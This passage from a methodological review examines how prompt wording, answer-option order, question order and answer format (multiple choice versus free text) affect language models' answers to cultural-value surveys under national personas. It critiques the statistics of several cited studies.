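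A milder version of this appears in the real data. The models' average answers about the qualities children should learn are so close that Yi-6B fails the test with a prompt spread of only 0.18. The models differ widely on homosexuality, so Claude passes comfortably even though its answers vary by more than a point across prompts. For national personas, a more useful denominator would be the spread between one model's answers under different country personas.

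Adding the two spreads is also a pessimistic choice. When two sources of variation are independent, their combined spread is the square root of the sum of their squares:

combined spread = √(seed spread² + prompt spread²)

For Mistral-7B on God, this gives 4.37 instead of 6.00, and the ratio falls to 2.30. Across all the cases that Nguyen and Ahmad list, the number with a ratio above 1 falls from 49 to about 37. They chose the plain sum as an upper bound on the noise and argue that this makes a ratio above 1 a strict finding. But an upper bound above the signal doesn't show that the noise is above it too. The bound can only show that an answer is safe, which it does when it lies below the signal.

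The sum of the two spreads also mixes temperature settings. For the open models, Nguyen and Ahmad measured the prompt spread at temperature 0 and the seed spread at temperature 1, two settings that would not occur in the same survey. At temperature 0, a researcher faces the prompt spread and very little else. The prompt spread alone exceeds the spread between models in about 14 of the 117 cases, or 12%.

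For the commercial models, the paper gives the prompt test's temperature as 0 in one place and as each provider's default in others. At a default setting, the thirty answers would differ partly by chance, so the prompt spread would already include sampling noise, and adding the seed spread would count that noise twice. GPT-4o-mini's answers on petitions look like an example. Ten repeats of a single prompt produced a spread of 0.52, and thirty different prompts produced 0.45. Rewording may have had no effect there, yet the ratio is 1.78. Claude's ratios err in the opposite direction because its seed spread is zero by construction, as Anthropic's interface offers no seed to vary.

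A low ratio does not guarantee a steady answer. GPT-4o-mini had a median ratio of 0.00, which put it among the most reliable models. When asked ten times with the same prompt whether most people can be trusted, it gave the same answer every time. But the ratio of 0.99 just passes, even though a prompt spread of 0.43 on a question with two options means that about seven of the thirty prompts produced the opposite answer.

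Even so, paraphrasing a prompt usually doesn't change the answer. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, found that on opinion questions a model gave its most common answer to 89% of paraphrased prompts on average, compared with 33% of prompts with the options reordered. The ratios above can still be high because the models' average answers are often so close together that a few changed answers are enough to obscure the differences between them.

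Nguyen and Ahmad also report a "sign-flip rate", the share of prompts whose answer differs from a reference answer. Any change counts, even from 8 to 7 on the ten-point scale, so despite the name, a flip need not be a swing from disapproval to approval. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on homosexuality, the answer differed in 25 of 29 prompts.

The paper also defines the reference answer in two ways. In the text it is Claude's most common answer, and in a figure caption it is the answer to the first standard prompt. The spread of 1.23 rules out the definition in the text. Only five of the thirty answers match the reference. If that were the most common answer, Claude must have given at least six different numbers, and the spread would be at least 1.7, the value for thirty answers divided evenly over six neighbouring numbers. The first prompt must therefore have drawn an unusual answer, and the 25 answers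 that differ from it may largely agree with one another.

### Rewording the question about God

Researchers also reword the survey questions, often for practical reasons. AceGPT-7B tended to refuse the question "How important is God in your life?", so Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" instead. With that wording, it looked like the least reliable of the ten questions, with a median ratio of 1.45 and a maximum of 7.31. When they restored the survey's wording, the median fell to 0.95 and the maximum to 3.16. The abortion question, with a median of 1.38, then looked least reliable.

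Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that a convenient paraphrase can move unreliability from one question to another without removing it. Their numbers also fit a simpler explanation. Since 1.38 is below 1.45, abortion could have ranked last without becoming any less reliable, because the question on God had improved. Either way, changing a few words cut one question's median ratio by a third and would have changed which question was dropped from the map.

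Missing answers may explain part of that improvement. Under the survey's wording, AceGPT-7B gave usable answers to the question about God for only four of the thirty prompts, and all four answers were the same number. The spread across prompts was therefore zero, which counts as perfect steadiness under the formula.

### When the model plays a particular person

How far these results carry over to prompts with a persona depends on whether a paraphrase shifts all the personas' answers in the same direction. Helm and Priebe (2026) studied this in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, using simulated shoppers described by age, sex, occupation, income and marital status. Each shopper read a customer's message, such as one about wanting to buy sneakers, and said whether the product appealed to them too. In most of the ten Mistral and Qwen models they tested, a given paraphrase tended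 to shift different shoppers' answers in the same direction.

They then divided fifty paraphrases of the sneaker message into two halves and tested whether the shoppers preferred one half to the other. Both halves described the same product, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate should have found a difference in about one run in twenty. In the worst cases, the standard tests found one in more than 80% of runs. Those tests treat each persona's answer as independent, but fifty personas who all react to the same wording provide much less evidence than fifty independent people.

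In the statistical model that Helm and Priebe use, the shift that a paraphrase causes has one part common to all personas and one part peculiar to each. Let v be the variance of the whole shift (the square of its spread) and ρ the share that is common. If two personas answer the same paraphrase, the common part cancels when a researcher subtracts one answer from the other:

variance of the difference, same paraphrase = 2(1 − ρ)v

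variance of the difference, different paraphrases = 2v

If ρ were 0.8, for instance, using the same paraphrase would remove four fifths of this noise. If national personas behave like the shoppers, a comparison of Egypt with Japan under identical wording is more reliable than the shifts on the cultural map suggest. Comparing two studies that worded their prompts differently would not remove this noise. National personas may not behave the same way as the shoppers, however, and a blunt tone might well affect an Egyptian persona's answers on religion more than a Japanese persona's.

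*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) includes a small check with actual national personas. Each country has four personas, three for different age groups and one for the whole population. Each persona consists of ten descriptors computed from World Values Survey data, such as "moderately religious" or "a guarded attitude toward strangers". The model then decides whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The score is the distance between the model's preferences (for the young over the old, for instance) and those that people in the country expressed, so lower is better.

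In a test with five countries and the 2024 model Qwen2.5-7B, rewording the instruction changed the score by up to 0.0370, and reordering the country descriptors changed it by up to 0.0081. None of the paired tests was statistically significant, but with five countries such tests can detect only large and consistent effects. The result is a hint that the wording of the instruction matters more than the order of the descriptors.

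Dao-Sy and colleagues also gave the same model personas from the wrong country, across twenty countries. The average score worsened by only 0.001 with a random country and by 0.003 with the most distant one. The gap of 0.0370 between the best and worst wording is at least ten times as large. This comparison exaggerates the importance of wording, because it sets a best-to-worst gap against an average effect, and the two tests covered different sets of countries. The country also mattered more for the larger Qwen2.5-14B, whose score worsened by about 0.02 with the wrong personas.

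## Does the order of the answer options change the result?

The order of the answer options can change a model's answer, even if the wording stays the same. This effect was often large in models released before 2025, though studies differ on which positions models chose more often. In the few tests of newer models, the effect is small on average but large in some cases.

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. It is called primacy bias when it favours the first option and recency bias when it favours the last. Label bias is a tendency to choose a particular letter or number, such as "A", wherever it appears. In an ordinary list, position bias and label bias look the same because A always comes first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates two further tendencies in yes-or-no questions, one towards a particular answer word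 and one towards a particular verdict.

### Three ways to reorder a scale

Researchers can reorder the World Values Survey's question about the importance of religion in several ways, and each tests something different.

| Place | Original | Reversed, new numbers | Reversed, same numbers | Shuffled, same numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 = Very important | 1 = Not at all important | 4 = Not at all important | 3 = Not very important |
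| Second | 2 = Rather important | 2 = Not very important | 3 = Not very important | 1 = Very important |
| Third | 3 = Not very important | 3 = Rather important | 2 = Rather important | 4 = Not at all important |
| Last | 4 = Not at all important | 4 = Very important | 1 = Very important | 2 = Rather important |

Reversing the answer options and renumbering them can reveal a bias without showing whether an option's position or its number caused it. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) and *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) both use this method. Suppose the original list runs from 1, "very important", to 4, "not at all important". A model that always picks the last option and a model that always picks the number 4 will both switch from "not at all important" to "very important" when the list is reversed and renumbered. If each option keeps its original number in the reversed list,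 the first model still answers "very important", but the second answers "not at all important".

Reversing the options keeps them in a logical order, but the middle option on a five-point scale stays in the middle, so a bias towards that position goes undetected. Shuffling can put any option in any position, but it breaks the logical order, so some of the change in answers may come from the list being harder to read.

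Earlier experiments summarised in *GYROval* (2026), which introduces a test of cultural values, suggest that the letters labelling the options are the larger cause of the bias. When researchers removed the letters and scored the content of each option, a measure of how unevenly a model used the options fell from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B-Instruct. Neither telling a model that the order was random nor asking it to reason before answering removed the bias. For models that researchers can access only through a company's interface, *GYROval* recommends varying the order and averaging the answers.

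### What averaging over both orders does

Suppose a model picks the last of four options 40% of the time, whatever it contains, and otherwise answers 2. In the original order the last option is 4, so the average answer is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8. In the reversed order the last option is 1, so the average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. Averaging the two orders gives 2.2. This cancels the pull toward one end of the scale, but the result is still closer to the scale's midpoint of 2.5 than the model's answer of 2 is.

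If w is the share of answers that go to the last place and c is the answer the model gives otherwise, then

average over both orders = w × midpoint + (1 − w) × c

The same bias shrinks country differences. Suppose that without it the model would answer 1 as an Egyptian and 3 as a Japanese person.

| | Without bias | Original order | Reversed order | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian persona | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
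| Japanese persona | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Country difference | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The country difference falls from 2.0 to 1.2 within each order, so averaging the two orders doesn't cause the loss or correct it. Comparing answers from different orders distorts the result much more. The Egyptian persona in the original order and the Japanese persona in the reversed order both average 2.2, so the difference between them disappears.

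All this assumes that both personas have the same position bias. A model might choose by position more often for countries it knows less about. If it would otherwise answer 1 on a four-point scale for both countries, but picks whichever option is last 10% of the time for one and 50% for the other, the averages over both orders are 1.15 and 1.75. That difference of 0.6 comes entirely from position bias. Comparing the countries separately in each order would reveal the problem, since they differ by 1.2 in one order and by zero in the other.

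### How large the effect is

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) ran the largest of these experiments on value questions. They changed each of 62 World Values Survey questions in ten ways, including reversing the options, adding typing errors, paraphrasing the question, and combining a paraphrase with reversed options. Nine models answered every version 25 times, producing 167,400 simulated interviews. The models, which include Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B, all date from 2024, so the effect sizes below describe older models.

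All nine models showed a recency bias. They chose the first option more often when the order was reversed and it came last. The increase was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, which chose it more than 20 times as often. An increase that large is only possible if the model had chosen the option less than 5% of the time, so the ratio makes the effect sound bigger than a difference in percentage points would. A later version of the study covers 18 models and 334,800 interviews. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that the later version found the bias in almost all of the models.

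It is less clear that the models chose the last option because of its position. Rupprecht and colleagues say that reversing the options renumbered them, but their printed example keeps the old numbers. If the options were renumbered, a bias towards high numbers would produce the same result. In the printed example, the reversal also moves "Don't know" from last place to first, which changes more than the direction of the scale.

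Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the most consistent models. Their spread of answers to the original and the changed question often matched exactly in more than half of cases, compared with fewer than 5% for Llama 3.2 1B. This test is easier for a model that gives the same reply every time, as larger models tended to do, because a single different reply out of 25 counts as a failure. Reversing the options reduced consistency more than removing "Don't know" or adding an emotional appeal did. Combining reversal with a paraphrase reduced it the most in every model but one.

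Rupprecht and colleagues also found that the larger models' average answers moved towards the centre of the scale when it had a middle option. On scales with eleven options, every model except Llama 3.2 1B chose the middle significantly more often than any other option. This would shrink country differences too, and neither reversing the scale nor averaging over both orders would reveal it.

None of these interviews used a persona, but *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested personas of demographic groups and reversed the scale in half of the samples. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers in the two orders differed by about 0.20, which is 0.6 of a step on a four-point scale and 1.8 steps on a ten-point one. In the simple model above, that gap equals w, so about one answer in five would be chosen by position, and differences between groups would shrink by a fifth. In every group,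 answers shifted towards the later options. If national personas behave likewise, much of this shift cancels out when a researcher compares two personas using the same option order.

Newer commercial models seem less sensitive to option order. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), whose test items do not come from a value survey, reports that models chose an answer 2.1 percentage points more often when it came first. In 82.7% of model-item pairs, all 33 replies were the same, even though 12 of them used the opposite order. GPT-5 mini was the exception. In follow-up questions, it favoured the last option by as much as 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no, but favoured the first by 15.8 points when it restated its view freely. Researchers therefore cannot measure a model's order bias in one answer format and use it to correct results in another.

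An overall score can also hide changes in individual answers. In *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI distorts the messages people write with it, reversing the agreement scale moved the summary measure only from 0.570 to 0.584. A change that small could also result from opposite shifts on different questions that mostly cancel out.

### How scoring can exaggerate the effect

Kamal and colleagues reordered the answer options and measured consistency, the share of versions that received the model's most common answer. It was 33% for opinion questions and 48.5% for factual questions. Both numbers depend on a detail of scoring, although the 33% looks like the strongest evidence that option order changes the result.

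After reordering the options, a researcher has to translate each letter back into the opinion it stood for. Suppose four options each appear equally often in every position. A model that always chooses "agree" then names all four letters equally often, so it scores 1 if the researcher translates the letters and 0.25 if not. A model that always answers "D" scores 0.25 with translation and 1 without. A result of 0.328 is close to the minimum of 0.25, so it means that the models followed position almost entirely if the letters were translated, or content almost entirely if they were not.

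Kamal and colleagues describe converting replies back to the original letters after replacing those letters with numbers or symbols. For reordered options, they mention only tracking the correct answer, which opinion questions do not have. The 48.5% consistency on factual questions also suggests a scoring problem. Some of those questions are school science, and the same models kept their answer under 94% of paraphrases. A model that knows the answer should usually choose it again when its position changes, so consistency should be well above 48.5%.

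The result for replaced labels is more reliable because the scoring is clear. Consistency on opinion questions was 0.771, compared with 0.888 for paraphrase. Changing "A" to "1" or to an unusual symbol therefore changed some answers, though far fewer than reordering appears to change.

### Random order and evenly split answers

Averaging over many orders can remove almost all the differences between the options' shares. If a model chooses only by position and each option appears in each position equally often, each of k options gets a share of 1/k. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found nearly this result in older models. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey, to 43 models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3.

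They first measured each model's bias towards the letter A:

A-bias = share of replies choosing "A" under random order − 1/k

All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it remained when the researchers also moved the letter A to other places in the list, so the label was at least partly responsible. They then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders and measured how evenly the answers were spread, using normalised entropy:

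normalised entropy = −Σ p log p / log k

where p is the share of each option. The value is 1 for an even split and 0 when every answer is the same. A 90–10 split between two options gives about 0.47.

Models not trained to follow instructions scored about 1 on every question. Their answers did not reflect that Americans divide almost evenly by sex but very few say they have given birth in the past year. Models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4, the best of them, was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

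An even split may be reasonable when a model has to state the sex or income of a person the prompt does not describe. This objection is weaker for opinions, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar pattern in selected models on about 2,300 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. The models looked most similar to the populations whose answers were most evenly split, so a country can appear well represented merely because its people disagree with one another. These were baseline answers, and a country persona prompt that works would move them away from an even split.

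### Do models share the human bias?

Option order also affects people, who tend to favour early options on paper and late ones when an interviewer reads the list aloud, though the effects are generally modest. A model that reproduced these effects might be useful for testing questionnaires.

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested nine models, seven from the Llama 2 family and two versions of GPT-3.5. They reversed the order of the answer options in 271 questions from a Pew survey of Americans and collected 50 answers to each version of each question. Seven models' answers shifted significantly, but in different directions. On the study's measure, where a positive value is supposed to mean a human-like shift, Llama 2 13B scored 45.8 and its chat version scored −9.3.

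The finding that models disagree is safer than the direction of the effect for any one model, because the printed formula can be read in two ways. It subtracts the count for the first option in the original list from the count for the last option in the reversed list. If the letters refer to positions in the list, both counts are for the same opinion, and a positive value means recency (choosing an option more often when it comes last), the opposite of what Tjuatja and colleagues expect of people answering in writing. If they had already converted the letters back to match the original list, as their appendix describes, the formula compares two different opinions.

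The models also reacted to changes that people tend to ignore. Reversing the options had no significant effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo (−2.7), but scrambling the letters inside words shifted the same measure by 16.0. No model matched the human pattern across the five kinds of bias in the study. These models are now old, so they are weak evidence about how current ones behave.

### National personas with shuffled options

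Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, come closest to comparing the effect of option order with the effect of nationality. They gave six models 54 personas, combining nine nationalities, two genders and three ages, and asked each persona the questions in Hofstede's Values Survey Module ten times. Their abstract refers to "question ordering", but the experiment shuffled the answer options, with each option keeping its number. The models (three sizes of Llama 2, two of Qwen and one Mixtral) are from 2023.

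To judge the size of the shift, Zhong and colleagues compared it with the distances between real countries:

relative shift = average of (b − a) / h

Here a is a country persona's average distance from the other personas in the same option order, b is its distance from the personas in the other order, and h is the average distance between the real country and the other countries in Hofstede's data. A value of 1 means shuffling the options separated the answers by as much as real countries differ. The results ranged from 0.23 for Llama 2 13B to 1.03 for Qwen 14B. In four of the six models, switching from English to Chinese caused a larger shift than shuffling did.

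Comparing the effect of option order with the differences between real countries makes the effect look smaller, because the model's national personas differed from each other much less than the real countries did. The study also reports a silhouette score, which is roughly 1 − a/b, where a is the distance between personas with the same option order and b is the distance between personas with different orders. Mixtral scored 0.64, so two of its personas with the same order were only about a third as far apart as two with different orders, even though nationality, age and gender varied within each group. The order made much less difference for Llama 2 7B, which scored 0.17.

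Shuffling the options is more disruptive than reversing them because Hofstede's formulas subtract one item from another. The indulgence score, for example, includes the term 35 × (item 12 − item 11). If a model picks whichever option is last 20% of the time on every item, reversing all the scales shifts both items by the same amount, and the shifts cancel. Shuffling might put 5 last on one item and 1 last on the other. The indulgence score then moves by 35 × 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 28 points, more than a quarter of the range that most countries occupy.

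### The order of the questions

In a survey of people, an earlier question can change the answer to a later one. Kang cites a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% when asked after a question about Al Gore. Gore's figure fell from 68% to 60% when he came second. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn avoided such effects by starting a new conversation for every question. Running a whole questionnaire in one conversation does not avoid them, because the model's earlier answers remain in the prompt.

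Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated the influence of those earlier answers in 22 open models. The prompt asked the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured the answer to another, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. Across 3,600 pairs of questions, the measure was

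coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after an earlier "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after an earlier "No"

A coupling of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "Yes" to 73%. The inserted answer shifted some later answers in the same direction and others in the opposite direction. In each model, removing a single pattern of internal activity left at most 17% of this effect. In one small Qwen model, changing only the system prompt reversed how the model used this pattern. Tao and colleagues put the country persona in the system prompt, so question order could conceivably affect two countries differently, but Armstrong did not test national personas.

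It is unclear whether models are more sensitive to question order than people are. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment on affordable housing, swapping the questions about nearby and distant sites changed a key estimate by 0.100 to 0.367 in four models. The human estimate changed by 0.036, which is not distinguishable from zero, but the uncertainty around that change extends to 0.235, a range that includes the changes in two of the models. *CAPE* (2025) found that the order of personality questions barely affected the results of two older GPT models but clearly changed those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B.

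Kang's own experiment shows another problem for studies that use a model's probabilities in place of repeated answers. Qwen3-4B gave nearly all the probability to one of the two answers in 17 of 18 pairs of questions, and in 7 of 8 when it played a survey respondent. Changing which label stood for which answer altered several results. When probabilities are this close to 0 or 1, changing the order either leaves the answer the same or reverses it completely, whereas in the Gallup poll it changed the answers of fewer than one in ten respondents.

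## Do multiple-choice and free-text answers agree?

The same model often gives conflicting answers in multiple-choice and free-text formats. In tests from 2024, two models agreed with about a third of the political statements when they had to choose an option, but disagreed with those same statements when they wrote a short text. It is harder to tell which format brings a country persona closer to the country's people, because someone first has to turn the free-text answers into numbers.

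Researchers can choose from a range of formats between these two.

| Format | What the model produces | Who or what scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | No text; the researcher reads how likely each option's label is to come next | Arithmetic |
| Bare number | "2" | A program |
| Option text | "Rather important" | A program |
| Reasons before a choice | Two or three sentences, then a number | A program, which reads only the number |
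| Forced stance in prose | A text that has to take a side | A person or a second model |
| Unconstrained prose | Any text | A person or a second model |

Even small steps along this range can change answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* reports changes when models answered with the option text instead of a number, and when they were asked for reasons. A model writes its answer in order, so its reasons can influence the rating only if they come first. In the study's printed prompt, the instructions put the reasons first but the answer template puts the rating first, so some models may have justified a rating they had already written.

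### Probabilities and written answers

The option with the highest probability can differ from the answer the model would write. Suppose a question has options A to D, and the model's reply would begin with "I" 90% of the time, "B" 6% and "A" 4%. A researcher who keeps only the option letters and rescales them gets 60% for B and 40% for A, but these figures reflect only 10% of the model's possible replies by probability. The other 90% would begin with "I" and might continue with "would choose A" or a refusal.

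*My Answer is C* (2024) compared the written answers of models trained to follow instructions with the probabilities those models gave to the first token (a word or part of a word). The probabilities heavily misrepresented the written answers. They were also more sensitive to the prompt's format and more biased towards particular options than the written answers were. The paper did not test other methods, such as calculating the probability of a whole answer.

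A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), altered the questions in many ways and found written answers more robust than first-token answers. The two were about equally robust for Mistral, whose first token matched its written answer. These models are now old, but a mismatch can arise in any model that begins its reply with something other than the option's label. It therefore matters for results like those of Durmus and colleagues, who scored option probabilities.

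### Choosing an option or writing a blog post

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared language models' forced-choice and free-text answers to the Political Compass Test. This questionnaire has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four degrees of agreement with no neutral option. They found 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 of which used prompts meant to force a choice.

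Without such a prompt, the most compliant of the ten models, a version of Mistral 7B, gave a valid choice for only 75.8% of the statements, and both versions of GPT-4 gave no valid choices. The forcing sentences ranged from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. No sentence worked best for every model.

In the free-text test, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B had to write an opinion on each statement for a blog post, a podcast or a similar setting. Each of the ten prompts also told the model to take a clear stance. GPT-4 then sorted the texts into "agree", "disagree" and "neither".

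GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 statements under most multiple-choice prompts but disagreed with them under most free-text prompts. Mistral did the same with 23 statements. No statement changed in the other direction for either model. Scoring errors are very unlikely to explain this, because GPT-4's labels matched those of human readers for all of the sampled GPT-3.5 texts and 99% of the sampled Mistral texts. GPT-4 only had to sort the texts into three groups, which is much easier than placing them on a ten-point scale.

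The one-sided pattern suggests a general tendency to agree when choosing an option, or to disagree when writing, more than it suggests 19 or 23 separate changes of opinion. This complicates the study's finding that free text moved both models to the right on economic questions and towards libertarian positions on social ones. A model that switches from agreeing to disagreeing moves away from whatever the statement asserts, so the overall shift depends partly on how many of the affected statements lean left or right.

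Free-text answers were slightly more consistent than multiple-choice ones. Across ten wordings of the prompt, Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 statements in multiple choice and to 10 in free text. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 23 and 13. Röttger and colleagues point out that the tendency to disagree may also explain this, since a model that disagrees with nearly every statement will rarely give contradictory answers.

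They recommend testing models in the setting where people will use them and limiting any claim about values to that setting. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the forced choice because it is a consistent and practical way to compare many models. That is a reasonable defence of comparisons within one format, but not of assuming that a model would express the same views in an essay.

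### National personas in four formats

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, made a similar comparison with national personas. Each prompt described a married, upper-middle-class man of 52 with higher education, living in Berlin, Dhaka or New York. It then put one of the ten cultural map questions or one of Hofstede's 24 questions in one of four formats:

- **Closed:** the question with its options or scale.
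- **Reversed:** the same question with the options or scale reversed.
- **Forced stance:** usually a proposition, such as "God is very important in our lives", with the instruction to take a clear stance.
- **Unconstrained:** the same text, with "Feel free to express yourself" in place of that instruction.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1. All appeared between January 2024 and January 2025, so the results describe older models.

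GPT-4o's answers to the question about God show how much the formats can differ. Playing the man from Berlin, it rated the importance of God at 6 out of 10. With the scale reversed, it answered 8, which corresponds to 3 on the original scale. Under the forced-stance prompt, it wrote that spirituality can be personal but that it "wouldn't see it as a universal necessity". Under the unconstrained prompt, it called the importance of God subjective. The two ratings differ by three points, and someone would have to convert either text answer to a number before using it to choose between them.

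Kabir and colleagues compared the answers to the map questions with each country's survey answers in two ways:

strict score = share of questions on which the model's answer matches exactly

lenient score = average of 1 − |model's answer − survey answer| / (number of options − 1)

On a ten-point scale, an answer that is three points off gets 0 in the strict score and 0.67 in the lenient one. Questions without a scale, such as the one about children's qualities, earn partial credit for each matching choice. For Hofstede's questions, the measure is the correlation between the ranking of a persona's six dimension scores and the country's published ranking. The next table averages the results over the five models for prompts in English.

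| Measure and persona | Closed | Reversed | Forced stance | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict score, Germany | 44% | 34% | 28% | 32% |
| Strict score, Bangladesh | 52% | 44% | 46% | 48% |
| Strict score, United States | 34% | 28% | 38% | 40% |
| Lenient score, Germany | 69% | 71% | 60% | 72% |
| Lenient score, Bangladesh | 73% | 73% | 78% | 72% |
| Lenient score, United States | 59% | 55% | 69% | 67% |
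| Hofstede correlation, Germany | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Hofstede correlation, Bangladesh | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Hofstede correlation, United States | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match a country's people better when the prompt does not force an answer. The table supports this for the American persona, which did better in both prose formats on all three measures. Results for the other two personas were mixed. Averaged across the three personas, the strict score fell from 43.3% (65 of 150 exact matches) for closed questions to 40.0% (60 of 150) for unconstrained prose, while the lenient score rose from 66.8% to 70.3%.

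The paper bases its main argument on how often each format came first. By the strict score, the closed format came first in a third of cases with English prompts and in about a fifth with prompts in the local language. On Hofstede's questions, one of the two prose formats came first in two thirds of cases. But if all four formats were equally good, one of the two prose formats would come first in half of cases by chance, so the advantage of prose is smaller than it first appears.

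The local-language figures are also unreliable. In the printed results for Bangladesh on the map questions, three of the four columns for Bengali prompts repeat columns for English prompts, each moved one place to the right, so at least one set must be wrong.

Kabir and colleagues also checked whether the models put the three countries in the right order on each Hofstede dimension. With five models, six dimensions and two formats of each kind, there were 60 orderings for closed answers and 60 for prose. The closed formats got 7 exactly right and the prose formats 14. The paper marks each perfect ordering as statistically significant, but three countries can be ordered in only six ways, so random guessing would get about 10 of 60 right. Prose did better than closed questions, but neither result is far from chance.

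In Bengali, prose answers did worse than closed questions. The average Hofstede correlation for Bangladesh was 0.38 with closed questions, −0.36 with a forced stance and −0.22 with unconstrained prose. Kabir and colleagues observed that the Bengali replies often lacked detail and reasoning. Short, vague replies are hard to score, regardless of how much information about Bangladesh the model has learned.

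### Does the gain come from the model or the scoring?

GPT-4o scored the free-text answers from all five models, including its own. The scoring prompt, which Kabir and colleagues print in full, contains the closed question and the reply, but not the proposition the model was answering. GPT-4o had to choose the option that fit the reply, or 0 if none did. Many replies restated the proposition, but if a reply began "I disagree" without restating it, GPT-4o had to infer it.

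Their sample reply about God shows how much judgement this takes. The writer respects religion's importance to others, prefers personal values and ethical living to organised religion, and calls the importance of God a personal choice. A reader could reasonably conclude that God matters little to the writer, that the writer is undecided, or that the reply doesn't answer the question.

Two checks suggest that GPT-4o's scores were mostly reasonable. The first two authors reviewed 200 texts without knowing which model had written them, and GPT-4o's scores had an accuracy of 95.7%. On another 100 texts, Kabir and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 3.7 using Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

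kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The result was high, at 0.81, but two models' scores can agree because the models share a tendency, such as giving hedged replies a middling number. The human reviewers and GPT-4o differed mainly on God, homosexuality and abortion, the three map questions with ten-point scales. GPT-4o readily gave a number where the reviewers often struggled to choose one. High overall accuracy can therefore hide weaker scoring on the questions where countries differ most.

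Scoring free-text answers near the middle of the scale would raise the lenient score without making the answers more accurate. On a ten-point scale, a 5 gets at least 0.44 whatever people answered in the survey, while a 10 can get zero. If every survey answer from 1 to 10 were equally likely, always choosing 5 would average 0.72 and always choosing 10 would average 0.50, although each would exactly match the survey answer one time in ten. This could explain why, overall, unconstrained prose raised the lenient score in the study but not the strict one. Another possible explanation is that the model writes texts that are more moderate than the numbers it picks.

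The prose formats also changed the questions. The survey asks how important God is "in your life", while the proposition is about "our lives", and the German persona's remark about a "universal necessity" answers only the proposition. Several propositions state one end of a scale. Someone who would put abortion at 7 out of 10 can disagree that it is "always justifiable", and a scorer who sees only the disagreement would tend to underestimate that person's acceptance. Someone who would put homosexuality at 3 can disagree that it is "never justifiable", and the scorer would then tend to overestimate acceptance.

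In Hofstede's questions, this change of wording can shift the score for a whole dimension. The power distance score includes the term 35 × (item 7 − item 2), where each item is rated from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance"). The proposition for item 7 is that being consulted by one's boss is of utmost importance, and the proposition for item 2 is that having a boss one can respect is of very little or no importance. A model that fully agreed with both would score 1 on item 7 and 5 on item 2, making the term −140. A model that fully disagreed with both could score 5 and 1, making it +140.

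No model is likely to be that extreme, but a slight leaning either way would shift power distance in the same direction for every country. The Hofstede correlation compares a persona's dimensions with one another, so the shift could improve the match with one country and worsen it with another. This could explain the jump in the American results. All five models showed that jump, so chance is an unlikely cause, but all five also answered the same propositions.

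Another difference appears in one printed example, "For the Germans, having pleasant people to work with is of utmost importance", which invites a judgement about Germans in general. That is closer to a forecasting prompt than to a persona prompt, and Wedgwood and colleagues found that forecasting usually gave better answers. The full list of propositions omits "For the Germans", so it is unclear how many prompts included the phrase.

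The study therefore shows that the answer format changes the result, but it doesn't show that free text reveals knowledge of a country that closed questions miss. A cleaner test would ask "How important is God in your life?" with and without the scale, keeping everything else the same. Researchers could also collect both a number and a written answer from real Germans, then check whether the scorer recovers the number from the text. The World Values Survey's data on these questions contain only chosen options, with no written answers to compare.

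Some researchers still want to move further towards free text. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Open for Opinion?*, argue that free text can reveal views the researcher did not anticipate and reduces the influence of the researcher's own categories. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* introduces DOVE, a method that uses a codebook, or list of values, to analyse longer writing. This avoids reducing an essay to a score on a ten-point scale, but someone still has to decide which passages express which value.

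### Adding a neutral option

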